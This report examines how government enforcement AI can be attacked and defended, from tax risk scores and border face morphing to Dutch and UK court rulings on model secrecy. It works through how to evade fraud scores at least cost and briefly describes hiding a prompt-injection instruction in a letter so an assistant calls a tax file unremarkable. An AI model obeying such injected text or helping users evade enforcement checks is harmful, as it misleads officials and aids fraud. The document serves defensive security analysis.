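# Securing Government AI Systems That Inform Enforcement: Evasion, Data Leakage, Intrusion, Redundancy, Audit Trails and Security Assessment

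## What government enforcement systems must be protected from

Tax authorities, police forces, border agencies and benefit offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose whom to check. A tax model ranks returns by how likely they are to contain an error, and an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. An *enforcement-support system* is any AI system whose output helps officials decide whom to check, stop, audit or investigate. An official usually makes the final decision, but the output largely determines which cases the official sees.

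The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS put most of the 126 under operational efficiency or under tax compliance and fraud detection, and 77 were still in development.

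Governments have a harder time defending AI against fraud than companies do. The people an enforcement system judges often gain by fooling it, and they supply much of its input, such as a taxpayer's return or a traveller's face. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that ID.me, a company whose identity checks several US state agencies relied on, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits.

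A wrong flag is also more serious in enforcement. A customer can leave a bank that wrongly blocks a payment, but nobody can choose another tax authority. A case that begins with a score may end in court, where the agency may have to explain why it picked this person and show that nobody tampered with the data along the way.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

An invented tax authority receives 100,000 returns from small building firms. Of these, 2,000 seriously understate the firm's income, including one from a roofer who left out the cash he took for a fifth of his jobs. A model gives every return a *risk score* from 0 to 100, and the authority flags a return for an officer to read if its score is at or above a *threshold*. An understated return that stays below the threshold is a *missed case*, and a correct return that reaches it is a *false alarm*. The *false alarm rate* is the share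 of all correct returns that the model flags.

| Threshold | Understated returns flagged | Missed cases | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,400 | 600 | 4,900 | 5% |
| 90 | 800 | 1,200 | 980 | 1% |

Raising the threshold flags fewer honest firms but misses more dishonest ones. In the table, a threshold of 70 sends officers 6,300 returns, of which 78% are correct, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%. Correct returns outnumber understated ones by 49 to 1, so even 5% of them outnumber the understated returns that are flagged.

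The IRS tracks a different figure, the no-change rate, which is the share of audited returns that the audit leaves unchanged. If the invented authority audited every return flagged at 70 without error, its no-change rate would be 78%. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. In an IRS pilot, a model for selecting individual returns was expected to yield more assessed tax per hour of audit but also a higher no-change rate, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

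### Where attackers can reach the tax case

The authority first gathers the roofer's return, his earlier returns, reports from his bank and the files of every other taxpayer into one store. The IRS's version, the Enterprise Data Platform, is meant to support new models for choosing cases. It holds more than 360 million individual and 160 million business taxpayer records, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026).

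A criminal group could use such a store for identity theft, and a foreign state could use it to study the finances of officials. Either would need an *intrusion*, meaning unauthorised access to a system's devices, accounts, software or data. An employee who already has access could commit *insider misuse*, which is the use of valid access for a purpose that the rules do not permit, such as looking up a neighbour's income. Stronger passwords do little to prevent this. In 2023 an IRS contractor admitted accessing a database to obtain the tax return information of thousands of the wealthiest Americans.

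Next the authority trains its model, often with outside help. The IRS awarded two contracts worth $7.9 million for its models of individual returns. A supplier's employee may copy the data, or the supplier may pass on a tampered component without knowing it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the US research laboratory Sandia, describes more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They exploited a file format that can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads the model.

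The finished model can also expose the records it was trained on, whether through the model itself, its outputs or files that the agency releases with it. This is called *training-data leakage*. In one form of attack, membership inference, the attacker submits a person's record and checks how confident the model's answer is. Unusually high confidence often indicates that the record was in the training data. The harm depends on what else that reveals about the person. The IRS model that classifies individual returns is trained on nearly all of a year's returns, so membership would show little more than that a person had filed one. If the invented authority had trained its model only on past fraud investigations, membership would show that it had once suspected the roofer.

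*Poisoning* corrupts the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training records, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters (the numbers it calculates with). For example, an employee might relabel old cases of hidden cash income as clean, and the model would then score everyone in cash trades too low.

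*Evasion* means changing the input to a working model so that it gives the wrong answer, without changing the model itself. The model gives the roofer's return a score of 84. Suppose an adviser had helped him split a suspiciously large bill for materials into three smaller lines before he filed, and the return had scored 68 instead. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could calculate which change lowers the score most. Others can submit trial inputs and watch the answers, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 trials, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A taxpayer who files once a year and never sees his score can't experiment this way, though an adviser with hundreds of clients might learn something from which of them are audited.

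Real attackers often evade models without mathematical methods. Researchers reviewed 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had been uncertain about and found 100 evasion attempts, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Attackers can also fool a model to get into a system. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of incidents by Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University for the UK government, describes two people in China who used a camera hijack to defeat a Shanghai tax office's face recognition. They set up a sham company, issued invoices to invented clients and took $77 million.

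Smith and Ingram judge that an ordinary cyber attack is often more practical than a mathematical one for someone who already has access to the computers. The threshold, for example, may be a single number in a settings file. By the figures in the table, a bribed employee, a maintenance contractor or an intruder who raises it from 70 to 90 lets another 600 understated returns through, while the model still scores returns correctly. An attacker who wants to disrupt tax collection, perhaps a hostile state, could instead lower the threshold to flood the system with false alarms. Doubling the false alarm rate to 10% would send officers 4,900 more correct returns to read.

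An officer then reads the flagged return. At the IRS, people review the model's output for corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million before a case goes to the field. For individual returns, the model proposes three issues, and the examiner and a manager can add to them or drop them. This review can catch a false alarm, but not a case that the model wrongly scored below the threshold. It also requires people, and Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff while it plans to use more AI.

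Data can also leak through the officer's own tools. If she pastes the roofer's file into an AI assistant to get a summary, the file may end up with the assistant's supplier or in a system connected to the assistant. *Leakage in use* is the exposure of data that staff or connected systems give to an AI tool while using it. The roofer could also hide an instruction in an attached letter for the assistant to call the file unremarkable. This is *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its operator.

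If the officer agrees with the flag, the authority opens an audit. The list of upcoming audits is worth money because a taxpayer who sees it can tidy up his books before the audit. A corrupt employee could sell the list, remove the roofer from it, or add a rival's firm.

Finally, the authority keeps a record of the score, the threshold and model version at the time, who opened the file, and what the officer decided and why. An attacker who can delete entries can hide what he did earlier. Accidental gaps can also cause problems, for instance when the roofer contests the audit and asks why the authority chose him. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that government auditors found the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models it used to select audit cases in a pilot.

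The record may also be used to train the next model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that data from daily operation are used in periodic retraining, and TIGTA has urged the IRS to refine its models with the results of closed audits. That advice is sensible, but it means that a falsified audit result can become a training example the following year.

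### Preventing, limiting and revealing harm

*Redundancy* is a second means of detecting, deciding or operating that still works when the first fails or is fooled. It can prevent harm, for example when the authority also checks the roofer's return against invoices from his customers. Rearranging the return then no longer helps him much, because he does not control their records. Redundancy can also limit harm by letting officers continue choosing cases by hand after an intruder disables the scoring system.

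Adding a second model does not necessarily add an independent check. Attackers can build a substitute model, find an input that fools it and then use that input on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which different models learned overlapping boundaries between classes, which helps such attacks work across models. Two models that work from the same tax return may therefore fail together. TIGTA recommended that the IRS combine several algorithms, known as an ensemble, to improve accuracy, and the IRS answered that it already did so where appropriate. TIGTA's suggestion to bring in outside data, such as industry benchmarks, looks more useful against evasion because the taxpayer does not supply that data.

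An *audit trail* is a record an agency keeps of who did what in a system, when and for what stated reason, so that someone can check it later. EU law requires logging for many enforcement systems. A log entry reveals harm but does not block the act it describes. It limits harm only when someone reads it soon enough to close the account or undo the change.

On the IRS data platform, 14 approved accounts carry elevated rights, such as changing system settings. IRS policy requires the agency to manage such accounts through a system that logs administrators' actions and can record their sessions. TIGTA found that none of the 14 was in that system, and the IRS could produce no evidence that anyone had monitored them. One account with elevated rights had logged in without approval after an administrative error. The IRS added a monitoring dashboard for its insider-threat staff in October 2025. The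 audit also found that some users had kept access to 38 datasets after they were no longer entitled to it. TIGTA used ordinary access logs to check what these users had done and found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records.

Logs can also fail for mundane reasons. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that audit-trail data from the IRS's asset-management system never reached the central repository because the staff who ran the repository did not know the system existed. In another audit, TIGTA compared a summary of failed log-ins that the Justice Department had sent the IRS with the underlying logs and found discrepancies for two of six users, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*.

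A *security assessment* is a documented examination of a system's threats and controls, done before use and at intervals afterwards. It reveals weaknesses, ideally before anyone exploits them, but prevents harm only if the agency fixes them. The IRS platform team recorded the problem with the elevated accounts in January 2024. More than two years later, TIGTA reported that the IRS had taken no action to fix it, because the platform sits on a Treasury network that the IRS's control system cannot reach. On 30 September 2025, the IRS had 21 open recommendations from GAO on its financial-reporting controls, 17 of them about information systems. GAO warned that the deficiencies raised the risk of someone accessing or changing data and programs without authorisation.

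An assessor also has to know which systems exist. GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory left out several tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases.

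## Face morphing at passport offices and border gates

At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the picture with the photograph in the passport. Face morphing is a form of evasion that blends two people's faces into a single photograph, called a *face morph*. If an applicant submits a morph and the passport office does not notice, the office issues a genuine passport that both people can use.

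In a hypothetical case, police want to arrest Bea. Her friend Ana, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport with a photograph that blends their two faces. Bea takes the passport to a border gate, where no officer looks at her. The gate checks Ana's name against the list of wanted people, matches Bea's face with the morph, and opens.

### Why the gate opens for both

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the gate opens if the score is at or above a *match threshold*. A high score therefore helps the traveller, whereas a high score in the tax example led to a check. Write M for the passport photograph, A and B for live photographs of Ana and Bea, s for the similarity score and t for the match threshold. The morph works for both women if

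s(M, A) ≥ t and s(M, B) ≥ t.

Suppose t is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. An ordinary photograph of Ana might score 90 with her and 20 with Bea, while the morph scores 74 with Ana and 71 with Bea. Both of the morph's scores are above t, so either woman can pass.

Raising the threshold to 75 would stop them both, but it would also stop Carl, an honest traveller whose nine-year-old photograph now scores 68. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality among the reasons two photographs of the same person may score low. If 2% of honest travellers score at least 60 but below 75, an airport whose gates handle 50,000 people a day would turn away 1,000 more honest travellers daily.

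Better face recognition has not solved the problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page describes tests of how often a morph matches both people whose faces it combines, with the threshold set to accept one in 10,000 comparisons of different people. Mei Ngan, who works on these tests, presented results for five leading developers at a 2026 workshop. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that their software wrongly rejects far fewer genuine pairs than it did seven years ago, but accepts morphs almost as often. This is probably because software that can recognise Carl after nine years has to tolerate large differences between photographs, and a morph stays within that tolerance. Ngan hopes that software able to tell twins apart will also resist morphs.

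Officers at a desk may do no better. People readily spot a blend of two faces they know, but border officers look at strangers. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde found that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as a match for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them beforehand improved their results by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Robertson suggests choosing officers with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

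Ong-de Jong (2025), who works for the Dutch interior ministry, however, reports in *The iMARS Project* that training reduced errors significantly. Her slides describe iMARS, an EU research project on manipulated passport photographs. This result may not conflict with Robertson's, because iMARS built online and practical courses for professionals, while Robertson's observers only learned what a morph was.

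### Known cases and unknown numbers

*Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes two real cases. In September 2018, German activists obtained an authentic German passport with a photograph that blended one of their members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. In September 2021, Slovenian police reported that airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 morphs in twelve months. These were part of a commercial trade that supplied Albanian citizens with Slovenian passports and a travel route to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw.

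The scheme came to light when an alert Polish border guard caught one of several passengers on one flight who had already passed through automated gates, Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry later said. The travellers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 each, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. If 40 customers paid those prices, the sellers took between €600,000 and €1.2 million in a year.

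Counts of detected morphs differ widely:

- iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*.
- In a poll at a 2020 conference, 61% of respondents said their country or organisation had detected between one and ten in five years, but 15% said more than 500, as Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* reports.
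- Science Norway puts the number of morphed passports that border inspectors have found around Europe at more than 1,000.

Several people in the conference audience may have counted the same cases, and the survey may have missed the agencies with the most cases. Even so, Ljubljana's airport police found at least eight times as many cases in one year as any surveyed agency had ever found.

None of these figures measures how many morphs are in circulation, which Ngan and Grother describe as unknown. They note that the known cases came to light during ordinary border and immigration work. The count therefore leans towards morphs that a person happened to notice, since a morph that fools both the passport office and the gate leaves no sign of a crime.

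Officials who suspect that a photograph has been morphed may never be able to confirm it. Australia lets some travellers apply for permission to visit through a phone app. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes app submissions in which Department of Home Affairs staff saw clear signs of morphing but could not be certain without the original photographs.

### How detectors work and how NIST tests them

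A *single-image detector* examines only the suspect photograph, looking for traces that blending leaves, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the iris and nostrils. A passport office can run one on any application. A *differential detector* compares the suspect photograph with a second one the agency knows is genuine, such as the picture a gate has just taken. It can use differences in identity as well as traces of editing. In the example, it might detect that Bea's face differs from the passport photograph in ways that ageing does not explain.

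NIST opened its test of morph detectors in June 2018, and any developer can submit one for free. NIST runs each detector on photographs its developer has never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) describes three tiers of difficulty: crude morphs from tools that anyone can use, morphs from automated academic methods, and high-quality morphs from commercial-grade software. NIST has since added morphs made with newer methods, including two that use diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators.

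The main results pair a detection rate with a false alarm rate. NIST can measure false alarms more precisely because it has many more genuine photographs than morphs. One test set in Ngan (2022) held 1,047,389 genuine photographs and 323 morphs. With 323 morphs, a measured detection rate of 72% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

In 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. A University of Bologna detector missed only 5% on one set of images, but the university had also developed the method used to make those morphs. When NIST printed and scanned the same images, the Bologna detector missed many more, and most other detectors flagged nearly every scanned photograph, genuine or not. That is a serious weakness for passport offices that accept paper photographs by post. The best differential detector missed at most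 16% of morphs across six sets, but only at a false alarm rate of 10%.

By August 2025, the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if their training had included examples from the same morphing software. NIST reported that detection could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90% across the morphing methods tested. A passport office cannot know which software a fraudster will use, so it is safer to plan around the lower single-image figure.

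In Ngan's 2026 presentation, a leading differential detector caught roughly 72% of morphs, the bottom of the 2025 range, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Ngan called the best systems very close to operational value and said that single-image detectors still struggled with new kinds of morph.

Other published figures look better but come from interested parties. The German security company secunet says its detector caught 82% of high-quality, manually made morphs in NIST's test at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. The iMARS partners tested their own detectors on a second public benchmark, run by the University of Bologna. According to Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform image quality research results encouraging*, the detectors met the project's targets of missing no more than about 10% of morphs at false alarm rates of 8% for single-image detectors and 6% for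 differential ones.

### A million applications and a hundred morphs

Those targets would be hard for a passport office to work with, because most of the photographs flagged would be genuine. Suppose an office receives one million applications a year, of which 100 contain morphs. Its detector catches 90% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. It would flag 90 morphs and miss 10, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine photographs. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,089 flagged photographs would be a morph.

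The table applies other published rates to the same million applications. The number of morphs, 100, is an assumption, and the row for the differential detector also assumes that the office has a trusted second photograph of every applicant.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Morphs caught | Morphs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Leading differential detector, 2026 | 1% | 72 | 28 | about 10,000 |
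| secunet's detector, stricter setting | about 1% | 82 | 18 | about 10,000 |
| secunet's detector, looser setting | about 4% | 94 | 6 | about 40,000 |
| iMARS target for single-image detectors | 8% | 90 | 10 | about 80,000 |

By secunet's figures, the looser setting catches 12 more morphs and adds about 30,000 false alarms, or 2,500 for each extra morph. Half of the alarms in the worked example would be real if about 11,000 of the million applications contained morphs, or if the false alarm rate fell to about one in 11,000. NIST ranks detectors in its summary table at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would still produce about 3,000 false alarms in a million applications.

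Spread over 250 working days, the queue is about 40 photographs a day, which one examiner could review at ten minutes each. The examiner would see a real morph about once every three days. Recognising it is harder than getting through the queue, because a good morph may show no visible flaw.

Ngan and Grother describe checks the examiner can make besides looking at the photograph. If the applicant sent a digital file, its metadata may include a date or place that contradicts the application, or the name of a morphing program, though a careful attacker would remove this. If Ana is renewing a passport, the examiner can retrieve her earlier photographs and check whether a scar or mole has vanished. The examiner can also search the office's whole photograph database, but this search is sensitive and the office should log it. The search should return Ana's earlier pictures with very high similarity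 scores if the new photograph is genuine, and with somewhat lower scores if it is a morph. A morph may also return pictures of Bea if she has ever held a passport.

A first-time applicant has no earlier photographs, so the examiner has less evidence. When doubt remains, Ngan and Grother advise the office to reject the application, keep the evidence and require a new photograph from a trusted source. If the office skipped the other checks and summoned everyone on the list, 9,999 honest people would have to come in for it to catch 90 morphs. If the examiner's checks first cleared 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 20% of the morphs, about 1,000 honest applicants would have to come in, and the office would catch 72 morphs rather than 90.

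Ngan and Grother suggest that an office with a low estimated risk could set the detector's threshold so that its reviewers can handle the daily false alarms. This is practical, but the number of morphs that get through then depends on staffing. An office that can review only ten false alarms a day would need a false alarm rate of 0.25%, and would catch fewer morphs at that setting. The office also has to estimate its risk without knowing how common morphs are.

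### Alarms at the gate

A border gate has a trusted live photograph of every traveller, so it can use the steadier differential detectors, but it has much less time. At the airport with 50,000 gate passengers a day, a 1% false alarm rate would send 500 more honest travellers a day to an officer.

Ngan and Grother mention two ways to accommodate them. The airport could loosen the face match to reject fewer honest travellers, but that would also let through more people who carry someone else's passport. It could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs themselves.

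For a traveller whom the gate has flagged, Ngan and Grother recommend a second inspection with a new, high-quality photograph. The officer can then compare three pictures: the passport photograph, the one from the gate and the new one. If the traveller is honest, the two pictures from that day should match each other best, and the passport photograph should match the new picture better than it matches the one from the gate. If the passport is recent and its photograph scores far below normal against the new picture, the passport photograph may be a morph. If the passport is old, ageing could explain the low score.

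Fingerprints can identify a person more reliably than a photograph. Some countries store them in the passport and usually take them in person. Ana's fingerprints would not match Bea's, even if the photograph blended their faces well.

In her 2026 talk, Ngan suggested starting with detectors that run in the background, without stopping anyone, and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This could also give agencies their first real evidence of how common morphs are, provided they count confirmed morphs and not alarms. The drawback is that a traveller with a morphed passport would already have crossed the border before anyone investigated.

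An official with a role at the EU border agency Frontex argued that morph detectors may still help border guards even if their error rates look too high, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks*. That seems reasonable given how many morphs Robertson's observers accepted, as long as guards treat an alarm as a reason to look again, because at the prevalence in the worked example, more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent.

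### Taking the photograph at the passport office

Detectors are only necessary because applicants can supply their own photographs. With *live enrolment*, an official or other trusted attendant photographs the applicant in person and sends the picture directly to the issuing agency. Ana never handles the file, so she cannot blend Bea's face into it. Ngan said in 2020 that this was the only sure way to prevent manipulated photographs, and NIST's 2025 guidance still lists preventing them at issuance among the most effective defences.

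Germany has banned morphed passport photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. Some of its municipal offices also let citizens have their pictures taken there. The ban alone would probably not deter someone who already plans to commit passport fraud. Ong-de Jong recommends that countries phase out printed photographs, take digital ones under supervision, and check that nobody registers twice.

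The cost depends on how people apply now. A country that already requires applicants to come in for fingerprints needs little more than cameras and some staff time. A country with postal or online applications would have to bring everyone in, some from a long way away. In the worked example, that means a million visits a year, about 100 times as many as if the office summoned only people the detector flagged.

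Ngan and Grother suggest reducing travel by letting trained and vetted photographers take the pictures at town halls or post offices. This would give fraudsters many more people they could try to bribe. Unattended photo booths need protection against tampering and must detect someone who holds a picture up to the camera. Phone apps are harder to secure because the applicant controls the device, and the Australian submissions show that people try to fool them. Ong-de Jong advises against enrolment by phone until the technology is mature.

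Live enrolment also gives the agency a trusted photograph for later checks. If Ana's previous passport already contained a morph of her and Bea, comparing a new morph with the old one might not reveal the fraud. A photograph that an official took would not have this problem.

Live enrolment does nothing about passports already in use. Many countries issue passports for ten years, so a country that introduced live enrolment today would still have morphs in circulation until 2036. If it issues about the same number of passports each year, half of those in use after five years would still carry photographs supplied by applicants. A gate that skips morph detection for such a country's passports should therefore check the issue date and skip only those issued after the change.

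## Evading tax and benefit fraud scores, and whether secrecy prevents it

Someone who knows how an agency scores a tax return or benefit claim can look for the smallest change that avoids a flag. Agencies often cite this risk when they refuse to explain their models. These refusals have led to legal disputes in the Netherlands and the UK, because secrecy also stops honest people from checking how an agency decided to flag them.

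### The cheapest way under the threshold

Suppose the invented tax authority uses a simple points score for small building firms. It counts three things about the roofer: the vans he deducts as wholly for business (a), his expense claims in suspiciously round numbers (b), and the quarterly reports he files late (c). His risk score is

3a + 2b + c,

and the authority flags any score of 10 or more. The roofer has a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, so he scores 6 + 4 + 1 = 11.

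Each way of lowering the score puts some burden on him, in money or trouble. Giving up the deduction for one van is a burden of 4, because he pays more tax. Disguising one round number is a burden of 1, and filing the late report on time is a burden of 3.

| Change | Cost | New score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One van fewer | 4 | 8 | No |
| One round number fewer | 1 | 9 | No |
| One late report fewer | 3 | 10 | Yes |

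The roofer therefore writes 1,987 instead of 2,000 and escapes at a cost of 1. In general, write x for the original return, x′ for the altered one, s for the score, t for the threshold and C for the cost of the change. The evader's problem is to

minimise C(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < t.

The altered return must also be possible, so its totals must add up and the number of vans cannot be negative. The van adds the most points to his score, but changing it is a poor choice because it removes only 0.75 points per unit of cost, while changing a round number removes 2.

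The authority could lower its threshold to 9. The roofer would then have to disguise both round numbers, at a cost of 2, but the authority would get more false alarms. Checking the amounts against his suppliers' invoices would raise his cost further, because his cheapest way to evade the score would then be to change the van, at a cost of 4. Making the van or the late report harder to change would achieve nothing while disguising a round number still costs 1.

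Secrecy raises the cost of evasion in a different way. If the roofer does not know the weights, he may file the late report on time, at a cost of 3, and still be over the threshold. If he knows only which three items count, he can still evade the score by lowering each by one, which brings it to 5 at a cost of 8.

### False reports and real changes

Disguising a round number is false reporting. It deprives the authority of a clue and changes nothing about the business. Filing on time is a real change in behaviour that the authority wants. Dropping the deduction for the van makes the roofer's return correct if his family uses it at weekends, and the authority collects the tax without an audit. But if he uses the van only for work, he has given up money he was entitled to keep because he feared an audit.

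An agency can safely publish an indicator if the easiest way to avoid triggering it is to obey the rules. Late filing meets that test, but round numbers do not, because a dishonest taxpayer can replace them with less regular figures and still claim invented expenses. The fact that people would change their behaviour is therefore not enough to justify secrecy. The agency also needs to consider which behaviour they would change, and it can do this separately for each indicator.

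### Experiments on models that score records

Researchers have found it easy to evade models that score *tabular data*, meaning records in rows and columns. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a *black-box attack*, in which the attacker sees only a model's decisions, on models trained with credit-card approval data. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested, including systems that combine many decision trees. Baseline results for simpler models, such as logistic regression, ranged from 30% to 60%.

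An attack can have a high success rate partly because almost any change would fool the model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore compares calculated changes with random ones of the same maximum size, using records of network traffic. The attackers calculated their changes using a substitute model that agreed with the target in about 98% to 99% of cases. When they could change each value by up to half a standard deviation, they fooled XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model, 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random changes. However, the experiment let every value change, so some of the resulting records may describe traffic that could not exist.

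*CaFA* (2025) is closer to the roofer's problem. It presents a method for finding changes that follow the rules linking a database's fields and take the attacker little effort, on the grounds that attackers usually want to make money. One of its examples is a phishing website that a detector had correctly caught.

Switching to another type of model does not look like a dependable defence. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compared four models on 11 datasets and found that those based on transformers, the design behind large language models, were more robust than traditional ones. But *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that tabular foundation models, which are already trained and learn a new task from example records, were generally easier to evade than the best conventional models. Giving them more or fewer examples had little effect. The credit-card attack also succeeded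 against the transformers it was tried on.

Some fraud detectors examine links between records, such as a bank account that appears on several claims. A gang can respond by creating new accounts and connecting them to its existing ones so that the whole group looks ordinary. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies such attacks, in which the gang tries to hide several members at once without seeing the model. It treats evasion as more realistic than poisoning here, because the gang does not have to act until the detector is in use.

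None of these experiments used a government's model, and their success rates probably overstate what a single taxpayer could achieve, because one taxpayer has little chance to experiment. Organised groups have more opportunity, especially with benefits, where claimants soon learn whether they will be paid. *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a ruling on secrecy by Britain's First-tier Tribunal, describes five people who made false benefit claims worth £53.9 million between October 2016 and May 2021. They used fake documents and, when officials rejected a claim, tried again until one succeeded, which is a crude black-box attack that requires no mathematics.

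In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller writes that US investigators told her about networks that behaved similarly, sending hundreds of scripted applications online and switching to call centres when those failed. She expects AI to shorten this process from weeks to hours. That is plausible, but her article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements. She recommends that agencies attack their own models before using them and at intervals afterwards.

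### SyRI and the Dutch court

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and others could ask to combine their records for a project, usually covering one neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education.

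A processing agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined records through a risk model. It then decoded the flagged cases and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people deserved investigation. Those people went into a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell them.

In court, the State said the model gave points for each indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged cases at a fixed cut-off. This is the same kind of score as the roofer's. The State would not reveal the indicators, because citizens could then adjust their conduct.

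The judges did not deny that people might do so, but they objected that nobody outside the government could check its claims about the model. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the claimants, a group of civil-society organisations, called it a self-learning system. The court could not tell who was right. It also could not see how someone would contest a risk report without knowing what had led to it.

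Discrimination was a particular concern because the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that searching those districts harder would turn up more irregularities there and so confirm their bad reputation. The court thought the model might draw links based on poverty or an immigrant background, and the court could not assess whether the safeguards prevented this. Analysts checked the flagged cases for errors, but their method was also secret.

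On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI rules violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. The rules failed because they gave no insight into the indicators or the model and had too few other safeguards to make up for that. The court still accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that risk profiles could be lawful, and it refused to order the State to publish the models from two projects.

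This allows a model to stay secret, provided someone independent examines it. SyRI projects began without such a review. Each agency judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with their own interest in catching fraud.

The State's argument was also weaker for some indicators than for others. Parliamentary papers had already given examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood. An earlier project, run in 65 municipalities, compared water consumption with claimants' stated living arrangements. A couple who falsely claimed to live apart could defeat that check by running the taps in an empty flat, so publishing the details might well have helped them. Someone with undeclared savings would have to either move the money or do what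 the government wanted and declare it.

### The British benefit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has resisted similar requests for years. When the campaign group Privacy International asked how an algorithm flagged people for investigation, DWP refused to disclose the categories of data or the code, according to the group's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2*. One DWP model scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff review the requests it flags.

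In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for the data protection impact assessments of its use of AI and profiling against fraud. These assessments examine how a project could harm the people whose data it uses. DWP replied that the documents described the data, the techniques and how staff interpreted the models, and that criminals could use this information. It was more worried about organised groups than individuals, because groups commit fraud faster and on a larger scale. DWP later released redacted copies.

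The tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in March 2026. It reasoned that criminals change their behaviour when they know where officials are looking. It also accepted that people can combine details that look harmless on their own.

There was little public evidence for this. DWP presented two large fraud cases, the £53.9 million one and another that relied on stolen identities. The tribunal noted that nothing suggested either group had used DWP data or knowledge of how the department processed it. When the panel asked a DWP witness for examples, she could not say whether criminals had used non-public information about DWP's systems, because another team handled that. The tribunal also heard evidence in private, including submissions about intelligence, so the full case may have been stronger.

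The tribunal also gave no significant weight to DWP's own opinion of the danger. It found that the department kept no register of what it had already disclosed, although such a register would help it judge what a new disclosure would add. During the hearing DWP reconsidered and released the risk ratings from all five assessments, which suggests it had withheld more than it needed to.

The Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in the UK, had also sided with DWP in a separate case, deciding that it could withhold remaining details of its Universal Credit anti-fraud models (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

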